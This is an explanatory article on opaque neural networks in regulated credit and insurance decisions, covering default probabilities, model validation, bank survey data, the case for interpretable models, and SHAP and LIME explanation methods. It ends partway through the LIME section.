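# Opaque neural networks in regulated credit and risk decisions

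## How neural credit models work and how banks check them

A model is opaque, or a black box, if people cannot follow in a usable way how it turns inputs into an output, even with full access to it. The best-known kind is the neural network, a formula built from many small connected calculations, with numerical settings that a computer adjusts until the formula fits past data. Banks and insurers have begun to use opaque models for closely regulated decisions, including who gets credit, at what price, and how much capital a bank must hold against losses. A bank that cannot follow how a model reaches its output will struggle to find faults in it, and a supervisor (the public authority that examines the bank) has less reason to trust the model. Some researchers conclude that these decisions should rest only on models people can read. Others would keep the opaque model and use a separate method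 to explain its outputs afterwards. A third group relies on tested performance and limits on use.

### What a probability of default decides

The central number in most credit decisions is the probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that a borrower fails to repay within a set period, usually a year. A lender estimates the PD from information about the applicant, such as income, existing debt and past payments. In the simplest case, the lender sets a cut-off and might refuse everyone with a PD above 8 per cent.

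The bank also uses the PD in several other calculations. Its expected loss on a loan is the PD multiplied by the amount owed at default and by the share of that amount it would fail to recover. If the bank would recover half of a £10,000 loan after a default, a PD of 4 per cent gives an expected loss of £200 over the year, and a PD of 10 per cent gives £500. To cover that loss through the interest rate, the bank must add about 2 percentage points at the lower PD and about 5 at the higher.

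Accounting rules also require the bank to set aside provisions for expected losses. Under IFRS 9, the international standard, the provision for a loan normally covers defaults in the next twelve months at first, then defaults over the loan's whole life once its credit risk has risen significantly. A rising PD is one of the main signs of such an increase. Capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, absorbs losses beyond the expected ones. The Basel framework, the international rules for banks, lets a bank with its supervisor's permission use its own PD estimates in a capital formula that regulators have fixed. If the model puts the PD too low, the bank therefore charges too little for the loan and holds too little in provisions and capital against it.

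The Basel Committee, which writes those rules, warned in 2001, when it first allowed banks to use internal models, that a black box staff do not understand well gives no confidence in the estimated probabilities of default (PDs). Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) recall the warning in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the arm of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors.

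Insurers face a similar choice when they underwrite, or decide whether to cover a risk and at what premium. They estimate how often customers will claim and how much each claim will cost. An opaque model can underprice some of those risks without anyone noticing. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the International Association of Insurance Supervisors' concern that such errors eventually affect an insurer's profits and balance sheet.

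### From scorecards to neural networks

The traditional tool is the scorecard, a table that assigns points to each fact about an applicant and adds them up. It is usually based on a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results into a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability of default (PD) with the formula PD = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A given change in one input always multiplies the odds of default by the same factor, whatever else is in the application. A scorecard is therefore a readable model, meaning that its form shows how each input affects the result. It is also somewhat rigid, because it cannot treat debt differently for different borrowers unless someone adds a term for that by hand.

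A decision tree works through a series of yes-or-no questions and gives an estimate at the end of each branch. A small tree is readable too. Banks get better predictions by combining hundreds of trees into an ensemble, in one of two common ways. A random forest grows many trees on random samples of the data and averages their answers. Gradient boosting grows the trees one after another, each new tree predicting the remaining errors of the earlier ones. Each tree in an ensemble can still be read, but the estimate for one borrower is a sum or average over all of them, and the influence of debt is spread across every tree that uses it. In practice a large ensemble is opaque as well, although it is not a neural network.

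A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. This function is often max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The first layer takes in the borrower's data, later layers take in the outputs of earlier ones, and the last layer produces the PD.

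Training starts from random weights. The computer estimates PDs for past borrowers whose outcomes the bank knows, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Developers choose the data, the number of units and the measure of error, but training sets the weights, and nobody assigns a meaning to any unit.

### A network small enough to read

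The following toy model has two inputs. The first, d, is 1 if the borrower has high debt and 0 otherwise. The second, m, is 1 if the borrower recently missed a payment and 0 otherwise.

PD in per cent = 4 + 2d + 1m + 3·max(0, d + m − 1)

The last term is a unit of the kind just described. It stays at zero until both inputs are 1.

| High debt (d) | Missed payment (m) | Calculation | PD |
|---|---|---|---|
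| 0 | 0 | 4 + 0 + 0 + 3·0 | 4% |
| 1 | 0 | 4 + 2 + 0 + 3·0 | 6% |
| 0 | 1 | 4 + 0 + 1 + 3·0 | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 4 + 2 + 1 + 3·1 | 10% |

High debt adds 2 percentage points to the risk for a borrower with a clean record (from 4% to 6%) and 5 points for a borrower who has missed a payment (from 5% to 10%). No single figure describes the effect of debt, because it depends on payment history. Statisticians call this an interaction.

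A model that only adds points cannot reproduce the table. If it matches the first three rows, it must put the last at 7 per cent, and a logistic regression matched to the same rows gives about 7.5 per cent. If a bank instead has equal numbers of borrowers in the four groups and chooses the additive scorecard with the smallest squared error, the estimates are 3.25, 6.75, 5.75 and 9.25 per cent. Their average is exactly right, but all four are wrong, and the scorecard understates the risk of some groups, including the riskiest.

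A network becomes opaque because of its size, not because of the interaction. With yes-or-no inputs, the bank could fix its scorecard by adding one line: "high debt and a missed payment together, add 3". Anyone could read the new scorecard, and it would match the network in every case.

Reading the toy network meant checking whether one unit was on or off. Once every unit's state is fixed, a network of this kind is only a weighted sum, as easy to read as a scorecard before its score is converted to a probability. But ten units allow up to 1,024 combinations of on and off, and thirty allow more than a billion. In a network with several layers, the state of a later unit also depends on the states of the earlier ones. Real inputs such as income are amounts rather than yes-or-no answers, so no table can list all the cases. The individual weights don't help much either, because quite different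 sets of weights can produce nearly the same predictions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that deep networks have thousands of parameters that interact in a non-linear way, and that nobody can conclusively attribute the output to combinations of the inputs. They also cite work on human cognition that puts the limit of what a person can follow at about seven rules.

A bank that holds the network's weights can still recompute any PD exactly and change one input to see how the PD responds. For the borrower at 10 per cent, removing the missed payment lowers the PD to 6 per cent. The same test works on a network of any size, but each result describes a single case and may not hold for other borrowers. An analyst who tested the effect of debt only on borrowers with clean records would report 2 points and be badly wrong about borrowers with a missed payment. The analyst could spot this mistake from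 the toy model's formula, but with a large network would have to think of testing the right borrowers.

### Interpretability and explainability

Writers on these models disagree about what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define interpretability as the extent to which a person can understand a model's inner workings, and so how it arrived at an output. They define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain to a person why the model produced that output. A model whose form makes it interpretable is also explainable, but an explainable model need not be interpretable, because a separate method such as SHAP or LIME can explain a network's output without making its inner workings easier to follow.

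The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the words the other way round: explainability concerns how a system made a decision, and interpretability concerns why, and what the decision means to the user. US banking agencies have defined explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, which is close to what the Financial Stability Institute's paper calls interpretability. The OECD asks for easily understood information that lets the people affected see how an outcome came about. Two clear sentences to a refused customer might meet the OECD's standard but fall far short of the US banking agencies' definition. What an "explainability" requirement demands therefore depends on whose definition it follows.

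The Financial Stability Institute's usage suits credit models better because it separates interpretability from explainability, which the toy example shows to be different. The toy network is interpretable because of its formula. A lender could also tell the borrower at 10 per cent that high debt and a missed payment together account for the result. This explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what drove the output, and anyone can confirm it by looking at the formula. A lender using a large network can offer an explanation that sounds just as good, but nobody can confirm it by reading the network's formula. Both interpretability and explainability are matters of degree. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable will often have to accept the answer "yes, to a certain extent".

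### How banks check a model

Banks had procedures for controlling models long before neural networks arrived. These procedures, known as model risk management, govern how a bank builds, checks, monitors, corrects and retires its models. The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the US Federal Reserve issued with two other agencies in April 2026, defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from decisions based on model output. Even a sound model can carry high model risk if people use it for something it was not built to do.

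A model needs more checking when its inherent risk is higher, and that risk rises with complexity, weak data and the number of assumptions. The amount of checking also depends on how much business relies on the output and what the output is used for. A neural network that sets default probabilities for a whole mortgage book rates high on all these factors. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note the irony that, because the requirements apply more intensively to riskier models, the demand to understand a model is strongest for those that are hardest to understand.

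Developers first state the model's purpose, then select data and test the model on cases it did not see in training. Out-of-sample testing holds back some borrowers, and out-of-time testing uses borrowers from a different period, which is a harder test because the economy may have changed. The model then goes through validation, normally before its first use. In validation, people able to judge the model objectively critically examine its design, results and limits. The Federal Reserve guidance divides validation into three components.

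**Conceptual soundness** concerns the model's design: the choice of data, the assumptions, the method and the evidence from development. For the toy model, a validator would look at the last term and ask whether debt really is riskier after a missed payment. It might be, since a missed payment suggests that the borrower is already short of cash. The validator would also ask how many past borrowers had both high debt and a missed payment, because an estimate based on thirty people is unreliable. A large network has no single term that can be examined this way. Where examining a model's theoretical construction is impractical, the guidance suggests measures of interpretability or comparison with other models. A bank can make that comparison by running a challenger model, a second and usually simpler model, on the same cases. Validators can then examine the cases where the two models disagree,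 though the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong.

**Outcomes analysis** compares the model's estimates with what happened. Out of 1,000 borrowers with a PD of 10 per cent, about 100 should default within the year. If they defaulted independently, chance would rarely move the count by more than 20, so 150 defaults would need an explanation. The cause may be a recession, since borrowers tend to default together when the economy turns, and it takes judgement to tell this from a flaw in the model. Validators can do outcomes analysis without seeing inside the model, which is why it is so important to the argument for using opaque ones. But the result depends on how they group the borrowers. The additive scorecard above would predict the right total number of defaults and pass a test on the whole portfolio. Only a test by group would reveal its errors, and with hundreds of inputs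 the validator has to choose which groups to test.

**Ongoing monitoring** tracks the model in use as products, customers and markets change. A PD covers the next year, so the bank can't fully check today's estimates until a year has passed. In the meantime, it can check whether new applicants still resemble those in the training data. When a model drifts out of its acceptable range, the bank can recalibrate it, rebuild it, or apply an overlay, which is a manual correction to the output that leaves the model unchanged, such as adding 2 points to every PD in one region. The bank can apply an overlay quickly, without knowing what went wrong.

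Banks check a model throughout its life using critical analysis that US supervisors call effective challenge. Under Federal Reserve guidance, reviewers need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Opacity mostly affects the first requirement, expertise. A capable reviewer can still challenge the data, the tests and the intended use, but may have only another model's estimate of why the model rates a certain kind of shop owner as risky.

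Validation is harder when the model comes from a vendor. The seller may treat the code, training data and method as trade secrets, so the bank's validators see less than they would of an in-house model. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, the same principles apply to vendor models, and the bank should learn what it can about the design and data and monitor the results itself. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, Japan's Financial Services Agency concedes that validation may have to rest on the best information available, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it.

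A validator may be unable to tell how a vendor's model works because the vendor keeps it secret or because the model itself is hard to interpret. A contract that gives the bank access would be enough for a scorecard that the vendor can already read. With a neural network, the bank would still understand the model no better than the vendor's own engineers, who can't fully explain how it reaches its scores.

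### How widely banks use these models

Neural networks are less common in credit scoring than one might expect from the debate about them. In 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB) and national supervisors held workshops with 13 banks that had reported using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that these banks mainly used models based on decision trees for both tasks, and used neural networks mainly for fraud detection. The difference makes sense because a fraud model raises an alert that an investigator can follow up, whereas a credit model helps decide whether a person gets a loan.

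The sample is small, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from it to the whole sector. The supervisors also picked banks that already used AI, so the workshops cannot show how common it is. However, the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) includes figures that allow a rough estimate. Ten of the 13 banks used AI for credit scoring, and they made up about 67 per cent of the large banks under ECB supervision that reported having such a system in production. That implies that about 15 of some 110 large banks reported one. The same calculation for fraud detection gives about 38. These counts are uncertain because it is unsettled whether logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's AI Act.

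The banks described mostly cautious practices. They tended to build credit models in-house and to run them beside older tools, at least at first. None used generative AI for credit scoring or let models keep learning after deployment. The latter matters for validation because a model that keeps changing soon differs from the one the validators approved. People made the decisions with the model's support, except on small retail loans, where some banks had automated the process. Most banks told the ECB that they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, but they had no common understanding of what an explanation is. The ECB did not assess these statements. Singh and colleagues observed that a few banks seemed not to fully understand how some of their models arrive at results.

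*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority of 118 firms, including banks, insurers and other lenders. Among firms using AI or planning to, 46 per cent said they only partly understood the AI technologies they use, while 34 per cent said they understood them completely. The main reason for partial understanding was the use of third-party models. Gradient boosting made up 32 per cent of all reported uses, far more than any other type of model, while traditional neural networks were among the less common types. Of the firms using AI, 81 per cent applied at least one method for explaining their models, so many must have had such methods and still felt that they only partly understood their systems.

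The two authorities published the fourth edition of their survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. Of 196 responding firms, 86 per cent used AI, up from 75 per cent in 2024, according to DIGIT's news report on the survey, *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The authorities caution that the respondents and the scope changed between editions. The 86 per cent figure is also a poor guide to AI use in credit decisions, because generative AI made up 56 per cent of the reported systems and the largest area of use was operations and IT.

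The figures on outside suppliers are more relevant to validation. Third parties supplied 39 per cent of all systems in the 2026 survey but 53 per cent of those that firms rated as highly material, up from 35 per cent two years before. Among respondents, 34 per cent named limited transparency into external systems as a constraint on using them. DIGIT reports that 94 per cent of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring.

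## The case for using only models people can read

A bank that only partly understands its credit model can add an explanation method, as many firms in the UK survey have done. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that for decisions with serious consequences, the bank should instead replace the model with one people can read. The paper, published in a journal in 2019, is one of the most widely cited statements of this view. It deals mainly with criminal justice and medicine, but its examples include credit scoring.

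### Explanations that must sometimes be wrong

Rudin describes an added explanation as a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the opaque model's outputs. If it reproduced all of them, the bank could use it and discard the original. Otherwise, it is wrong about some borrowers (one in ten if it agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time), and the bank generally can't tell which.

The toy network shows why that tenth can matter. An analyst might explain it as "start at 4 per cent, add 2 points for high debt and 1 for a missed payment". This matches the network for three of the four groups, but for borrowers with both problems it gives 7 per cent when the network gives 10. If a tenth of borrowers have both, the explanation is right 90 per cent of the time, but all its errors are about the riskiest borrowers.

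An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a secret formula that US courts use to predict reoffending, with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on other facts, such as age and criminal history, which correlate with race. A lender's explanation could name a borrower's postcode when the model had used only income. Defaults are also rare in credit data, and *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models* (Fabbretti et al., 2026) cites evidence that explanation methods can become less stable in such data, both in how they rank inputs and in how much they estimate each input contributes.

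This argument works best against explanations that claim to describe the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "without the missed payment this borrower's PD would be 6 per cent", can be exactly true. Rudin objects that partial explanations often leave out too much to help anyone find a fault.

### Finding errors before they do harm

Experts can check a readable model against what they know before anyone relies on it. Rudin (2025) recalls in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that she came to this view while predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from messy records, some more than a century old. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. But the power company's engineers could follow a logistic regression, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem, which significantly improved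 the predictions. This is Rudin's account of her own project, and no rival team tried the same thing with an opaque model.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, say that a readable model lets users decide whether to trust it, and that users may well decide not to. They also say that some applications, such as advertising, can do without readable models.

Rudin also objects to the number of inputs that complicated models need. COMPAS uses more than 130. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one error. This is an argument for using fewer inputs rather than for readability, since a readable model with 130 inputs would have the same problem.

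### Who has to prove what

Rudin proposes two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter rule would ban the use of an opaque model if a readable one performed equally well. The weaker rule would require an organisation that introduced an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. Even the weaker rule would force developers to try building a readable model. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning never do. Rudin thinks money is part of the reason, since a company that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell a formula simple enough for its customers to copy.

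There is also a theoretical reason to expect such attempts to succeed. Loan outcomes are noisy because two people with identical applications may fare differently if one loses a job. This noise makes it hard to tell good models apart, so many different models predict about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. A large and varied set of good models probably includes some simple ones. According to Rudin's 2025 essay, a scorecard at Fair Isaac, the US credit-scoring company, slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights.

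The theory suggests that a good readable model is likely to exist, but doesn't guarantee it. It also concerns average performance. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that models with similar average error can differ in fairness and in the importance they give to each variable. A bank can therefore pick a better model, but it can also pick a worse one without noticing. The additive scorecard fitted to the toy example had exactly the right average but understated the risk of the riskiest group.

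Rudin's stricter rule leaves open what a bank should do when an opaque model is slightly more accurate. She had never found a high-stakes task that required an opaque model, but whether lenders have found one depends on performance tests. Others take a milder version of her position. Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024), in *Explainable AI Policy*, want policymakers to distinguish explanations built into a model from those added later, especially where risks are high. All three work for a company that is developing its own explainable models. The international insurance supervisors' guidance, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, suggests that insurers could deploy only simple, explainable systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models.

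### Additive models

The readable models on offer go well beyond the scorecard. The most important for credit is the generalised additive model:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j)

Here y is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 otherwise, so its expected value E[y] is the PD. The model starts from a constant, β₀, and adds points for each input x_j according to that input's own curve, f_j. The function g sets the scale on which the points add up. Credit models usually use the logarithm of the odds. If every curve is then a straight line, the result is an ordinary logistic regression. Other curves can describe patterns that a straight line can't. In an example from Rudin's 2025 essay, the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off.

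An explainable boosting machine learns these curves from small decision trees. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) describes the procedure. The algorithm fits a small tree to one input, calculates the remaining errors, and fits a tree for the next input to those errors. It cycles through the inputs this way, sometimes for as many as ten thousand iterations. Each tree changes the estimate only slightly, so the order of the inputs hardly matters. The algorithm then adds up all the trees for each input into a single curve. Ordinary gradient boosting produces no such curve because one tree can mix several inputs. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that the model also provides exact explanations of individual cases, because its prediction is a sum.

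A neural additive model uses a small neural network for each curve. Each network has a single input, so it can be drawn as a line on a graph, and nobody has to follow the units inside. *Neural Additive Experts* (2026) is one of several recent variants.

Purely additive models miss interactions, so developers often add terms for selected pairs of inputs, which they can plot as a heat map. The toy network needs only one, the extra line for high debt and a missed payment together. In percentage points rather than log-odds, the model is:

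PD in per cent = 4 + 2d + 1m + 3dm

The product dm is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Yet the same model can look quite different. Training programs often fit the single-input terms first and then fit the interaction to the errors that remain. With equal numbers of borrowers in the four groups, that produces these terms:

| High debt | Missed payment | Average | Debt term | Payment term | Interaction | PD |
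|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.25 | −1.75 | −1.25 | +0.75 | 4% |
| 1 | 0 | 6.25 | +1.75 | −1.25 | −0.75 | 6% |
| 0 | 1 | 6.25 | −1.75 | +1.25 | −0.75 | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 6.25 | +1.75 | +1.25 | +0.75 | 10% |

On its own, the interaction column seems to penalise the safest borrowers and reward high debt. It makes sense only as a correction to the other terms.

Schwartz and colleagues found a similar puzzle in data from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender. Their model's interaction plot suggested that people with small loans and high incomes defaulted more often than people with large loans and low incomes, although the separate curves for loan size and income looked sensible. They thought the plot contradicted basic financial reasoning, but the toy table shows that a correct model can contain such a term. A validator would have to add up all the terms before calling it an error.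 Still, the plot shows the validator which term to check, which a large neural network would not.

Their remedy was to cut the model from 87 inputs to 10 and to consider dropping all interactions, because nine of them improved the model's score by at most 0.4 per cent. That may be reasonable for Lending Club, but in the toy example, dropping the interaction would bring back the scorecard's errors.

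Lenders can also keep the familiar scorecard and add a nonlinear part. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) traces this approach through earlier research. In one version, decision trees with one or two splits find useful thresholds and combinations of variables, and a logistic regression then assigns points to them.

### Monotonic constraints

A monotonic constraint stops a model from responding to an input in the wrong direction. For example, more missed payments must never lower the PD. Without the constraint, a model might lower it if the data held only a few borrowers with five missed payments and most of them happened to repay. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, considers any model that breaks the constraint unacceptable, however accurate it is, so the constraint must hold for every possible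 applicant. Tan calls gradient boosting with such constraints the de facto standard in credit modelling.

In boosted trees, the software restricts the splits and the values at the ends of branches so that the PD cannot move in the wrong direction. In a neural network, developers can require every weight to be zero or more and use only units whose output never falls when their input rises. The toy network already meets both conditions, so neither high debt nor a missed payment can lower its PD. A network with thousands of such units would have the same guarantee and still be opaque. A validator can learn the direction of an effect from the constraint, but not its size.

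Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained boosted trees with and without monotonicity constraints on five public datasets to measure how much the constraints reduce performance. One measure was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. On Lending Club data, with more than 800,000 training loans and constraints on 3 of 8 inputs, the AUC fell by an average of 0.1 per cent. On Polish company bankruptcies, with about 7,400 training cases and constraints on 41 of 64 inputs, it fell by 2.4 per cent, and the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome grew by 12.9 per cent. For a bank that uses PDs to set provisions and capital, this last figure matters more than the AUC, because the bank needs the right level of risk as well as the right ranking. Five datasets are too few to show whether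 the small sample or the many constraints caused the larger losses on the Polish data.

Tan extends the guarantee to payment histories. A network processes a borrower's balances month by month and keeps two running figures, a total that gives older months less weight and the highest balance-based value so far. A rise in any past balance cannot lower either figure, so Tan can prove that it cannot lower the score. These learned figures added nothing when the final model could also use a large, unconstrained set of hand-built inputs. They helped most when the rules allowed only auditable summaries, but still recovered only about 5 per cent of the accuracy lost to that restriction. When the network was trained on mortgages from boom years and tested on defaults in the crisis, the gain was unreliable until Tan let economic data adjust how the network processed each history. The guarantee covers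 only the direction in which the score can move, so the PD can still be too high or too low when the economy turns.

### How many terms a person can follow

An additive model with 87 inputs has 87 curves and 3,741 possible pairs of inputs. Its form is readable, but few people could say what the model does as a whole. Rudin also uses a limit of about seven items that people can handle at once, which she takes from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. The limit is nearer four in a later paper she cites.

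These limits apply to what someone can hold in mind at once. A validator with a month to review a model can check far more than seven curves, one at a time. Judging how the curves work together is harder, particularly when inputs overlap. If a model uses both total debt and credit card debt, it may add too many points for one and subtract some through the other. Both curves then look odd, even though the total is right. Rudin accepts that correlated inputs allow very different linear models to perform equally well, and sees this as a chance for experts to choose the most sensible one.

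The usual way to keep a model small is to penalise its size during training. The computer minimises the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, a rule stays only if it reduces that share by at least 1 percentage point. Finding the exact minimum can take a lot of computing, and Rudin concedes that readable models often need more effort and expertise to build.

Rudin also describes long models that yield short reasons. A lender might refuse anyone who meets any of several hundred conditions, such as "at least four bad past trades", but would need to tell the applicant only the condition that applied. The validator would still have to check them all. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) also seeks short reasons, for models trained on data that included about 10,500 home-equity credit records with 23 inputs. It searches for the smallest set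 of inputs that is enough to explain an output, so even a readable model may need a further method to make its reasons short.

### Whether people notice a clear model's mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's workings helps people use it. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. In the first three, the model had either two inputs or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or did not. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions.

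The two-input model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, it predicted about $1.5 million, which was far too high. A participant who noticed the strange layout should have estimated a much lower price.

| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Effect of a clear model on corrections to the $1.5 million prediction |
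|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller corrections (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Smaller corrections (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants first gave their own estimate | No significant difference (p = 0.847) |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about the odd layout | Smaller corrections without the warning (p < 0.001), no difference with it (p = 0.996) |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if seeing the coefficients had no effect. The differences were statistically clear but small. The published variance figures imply a gap of about $37,000 in the first experiment and about $6,700 on a prediction of $150,000 in the second.

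Clear models did have one advantage, in that people who saw the two-input model's coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients distracted participants from the apartment itself, which would explain why a warning removed the effect. In the first two experiments, participants who saw all eight coefficients did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices, even though eight inputs would be few for a credit model.

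Defenders of readable models can answer that the participants were lay people judging one case at a time, much as a loan officer does, whereas a validator examines the whole model before the bank uses it. The researchers themselves did something close to validation when they read the coefficients, saw that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, and designed apartments that would expose the mistake. They say this would have been harder with a black box. A lender could also copy their remedies by flagging unusual applications, or by asking loan officers for their own estimate before showing them the model's. The experiments therefore give reason to doubt that staff will catch errors simply because they can see the formula, but much less reason to doubt that experts can find those errors in advance. The only evidence they offer that experts can do so is the researchers' own example, since none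 of the four experiments tested data scientists or credit specialists.

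## The case for opaque models with explanations added afterwards

Supporters of added explanations would let a lender use an opaque model if other methods can show what drives its output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that, for critical decisions, supervisors could require either readable models or, at the least, explanation methods that are informative enough. They also summarise guidance from the international insurance supervisors, under which an insurer could use a complex model with tools such as SHAP or LIME, provided it recognises the tools' limits. If the risks are high or the tools too weak, the insurer could turn to a simpler model. If it keeps a model that it cannot explain well enough, it should consider other safeguards, such as human oversight.

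The quality of explanations also matters legally, because US lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons specifically and accurately. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the non-profit FinRegLab drew up in discussions with banks, suggests that lenders check whether each explanation method is reliable in the setting where they use it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank supervisor that convened the framework's working group, has not endorsed the document.

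### Explaining a model and explaining one decision

A global explanation describes how a model behaves overall, while a local explanation identifies what drove a single output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect developers, validators and supervisors to need mainly global explanations, and refused customers to need local ones. For the toy network, a global explanation might be that high debt and a missed payment each raise the PD, and that each matters more when the other is present. A local explanation would show the borrower with a PD of 10 per cent how much each problem contributed to it.

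An explanation of the whole model and an explanation of a single decision cannot replace each other. Few borrowers have a past bankruptcy, so bankruptcy may rank low in a summary of the whole model and still decide the outcome for those who have one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that an explanation can be faithful to the model near one case but not elsewhere. They suggest that people who have to judge a whole model should look at explanations of a small, varied set of individual cases.

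### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP gives each input a share of the model's output. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it was one of the two most widely used methods in the 2024 survey of UK financial firms. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. The share of input i is:

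φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs, and S is any group of them that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the borrower's actual values and the rest are set to some baseline. The last bracket is the change in output when i is added to S. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. SHAP thus adds the borrower's inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output from each one.

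For the borrower at 10 per cent, take as the baseline someone with low debt and no missed payment, whose PD is 4 per cent. With two inputs there are only two orders:

| Order | High debt adds | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 2 points (4 to 6) | 4 points (6 to 10) |
| Missed payment first | 5 points (5 to 10) | 1 point (4 to 5) |
| Average | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |

The shares add up to the 6-point difference between the baseline and the borrower. Debt's share is its own 2 points plus half of the 3-point interaction, and the missed payment's share is its own 1 point plus the other half.

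Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that give each input a share and add the shares up, only SHAP meets three conditions. The shares must add up exactly to the model's output, and an absent input must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much in every combination, its share must not fall. The first condition partly answers Rudin's objection that explanations are wrong for some borrowers, since exact SHAP shares always add up to the output.

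However, the equal split is a convention, and readers can easily mistake it for a forecast. The insurance supervisors' guidance gives the example of telling a driver that driving history had a 40 per cent impact on the premium. Similarly, a lender could tell the toy borrower that debt accounts for 58 per cent of the extra risk. Clearing the debt would cut the PD from 10 to 5 per cent, which removes 83 per cent of the extra risk, but the borrower might expect it to remove only 58 per cent.

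The shares also depend on the baseline. Lundberg and Lee start from the model's average output, which is 6.25 per cent if the four groups of borrowers are equally large. This baseline assigns 2.125 points to debt and 1.625 to the missed payment. Both sets of figures are correct, but the first compares the borrower with the safest group and the second with the average borrower.

Correlated inputs cause a further difficulty. Suppose a model sets the PD at 4 per cent, adds 2 points for high debt and ignores the postcode. Suppose also that half of all borrowers have high debt and live in one postcode, while the other half live in another. The average PD is 5 per cent. For a high-debt borrower, knowing either the debt or the postcode raises the expected PD to 6 per cent, so Lundberg and Lee's definition attributes half a point to each. To simplify the calculation, they also allow the inputs to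 be treated as independent. The postcode is then correctly attributed nothing, but the method has to run the model on nonexistent borrowers, such as one with high debt in the low-debt postcode.

An exact calculation requires the output for every combination of inputs, and twenty inputs have more than a million combinations. In practice, software samples the combinations or uses shortcuts designed for a particular type of model.

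A validator can turn the local figures into a global summary by averaging the size of each input's share over many borrowers. With the average baseline, the toy network gives 1.75 points for debt and 1.25 for missed payments. The summary ranks the inputs correctly but does not show that they interact.

### How LIME fits a simpler model nearby

LIME explains a single output by fitting a simple model that only has to work for similar cases. Ribeiro and colleagues change the borrower's data in many small ways, record the opaque model's output each time, and choose the simple model g that minimises:

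L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f is the opaque model, x is the borrower and each z is an altered version of the borrower's data. L adds up the squared differences between the two models' outputs. The weight π_x(z) shrinks as z becomes less like x, so errors on very different cases have little effect on L. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which may be a limit on the number of inputs g can use.

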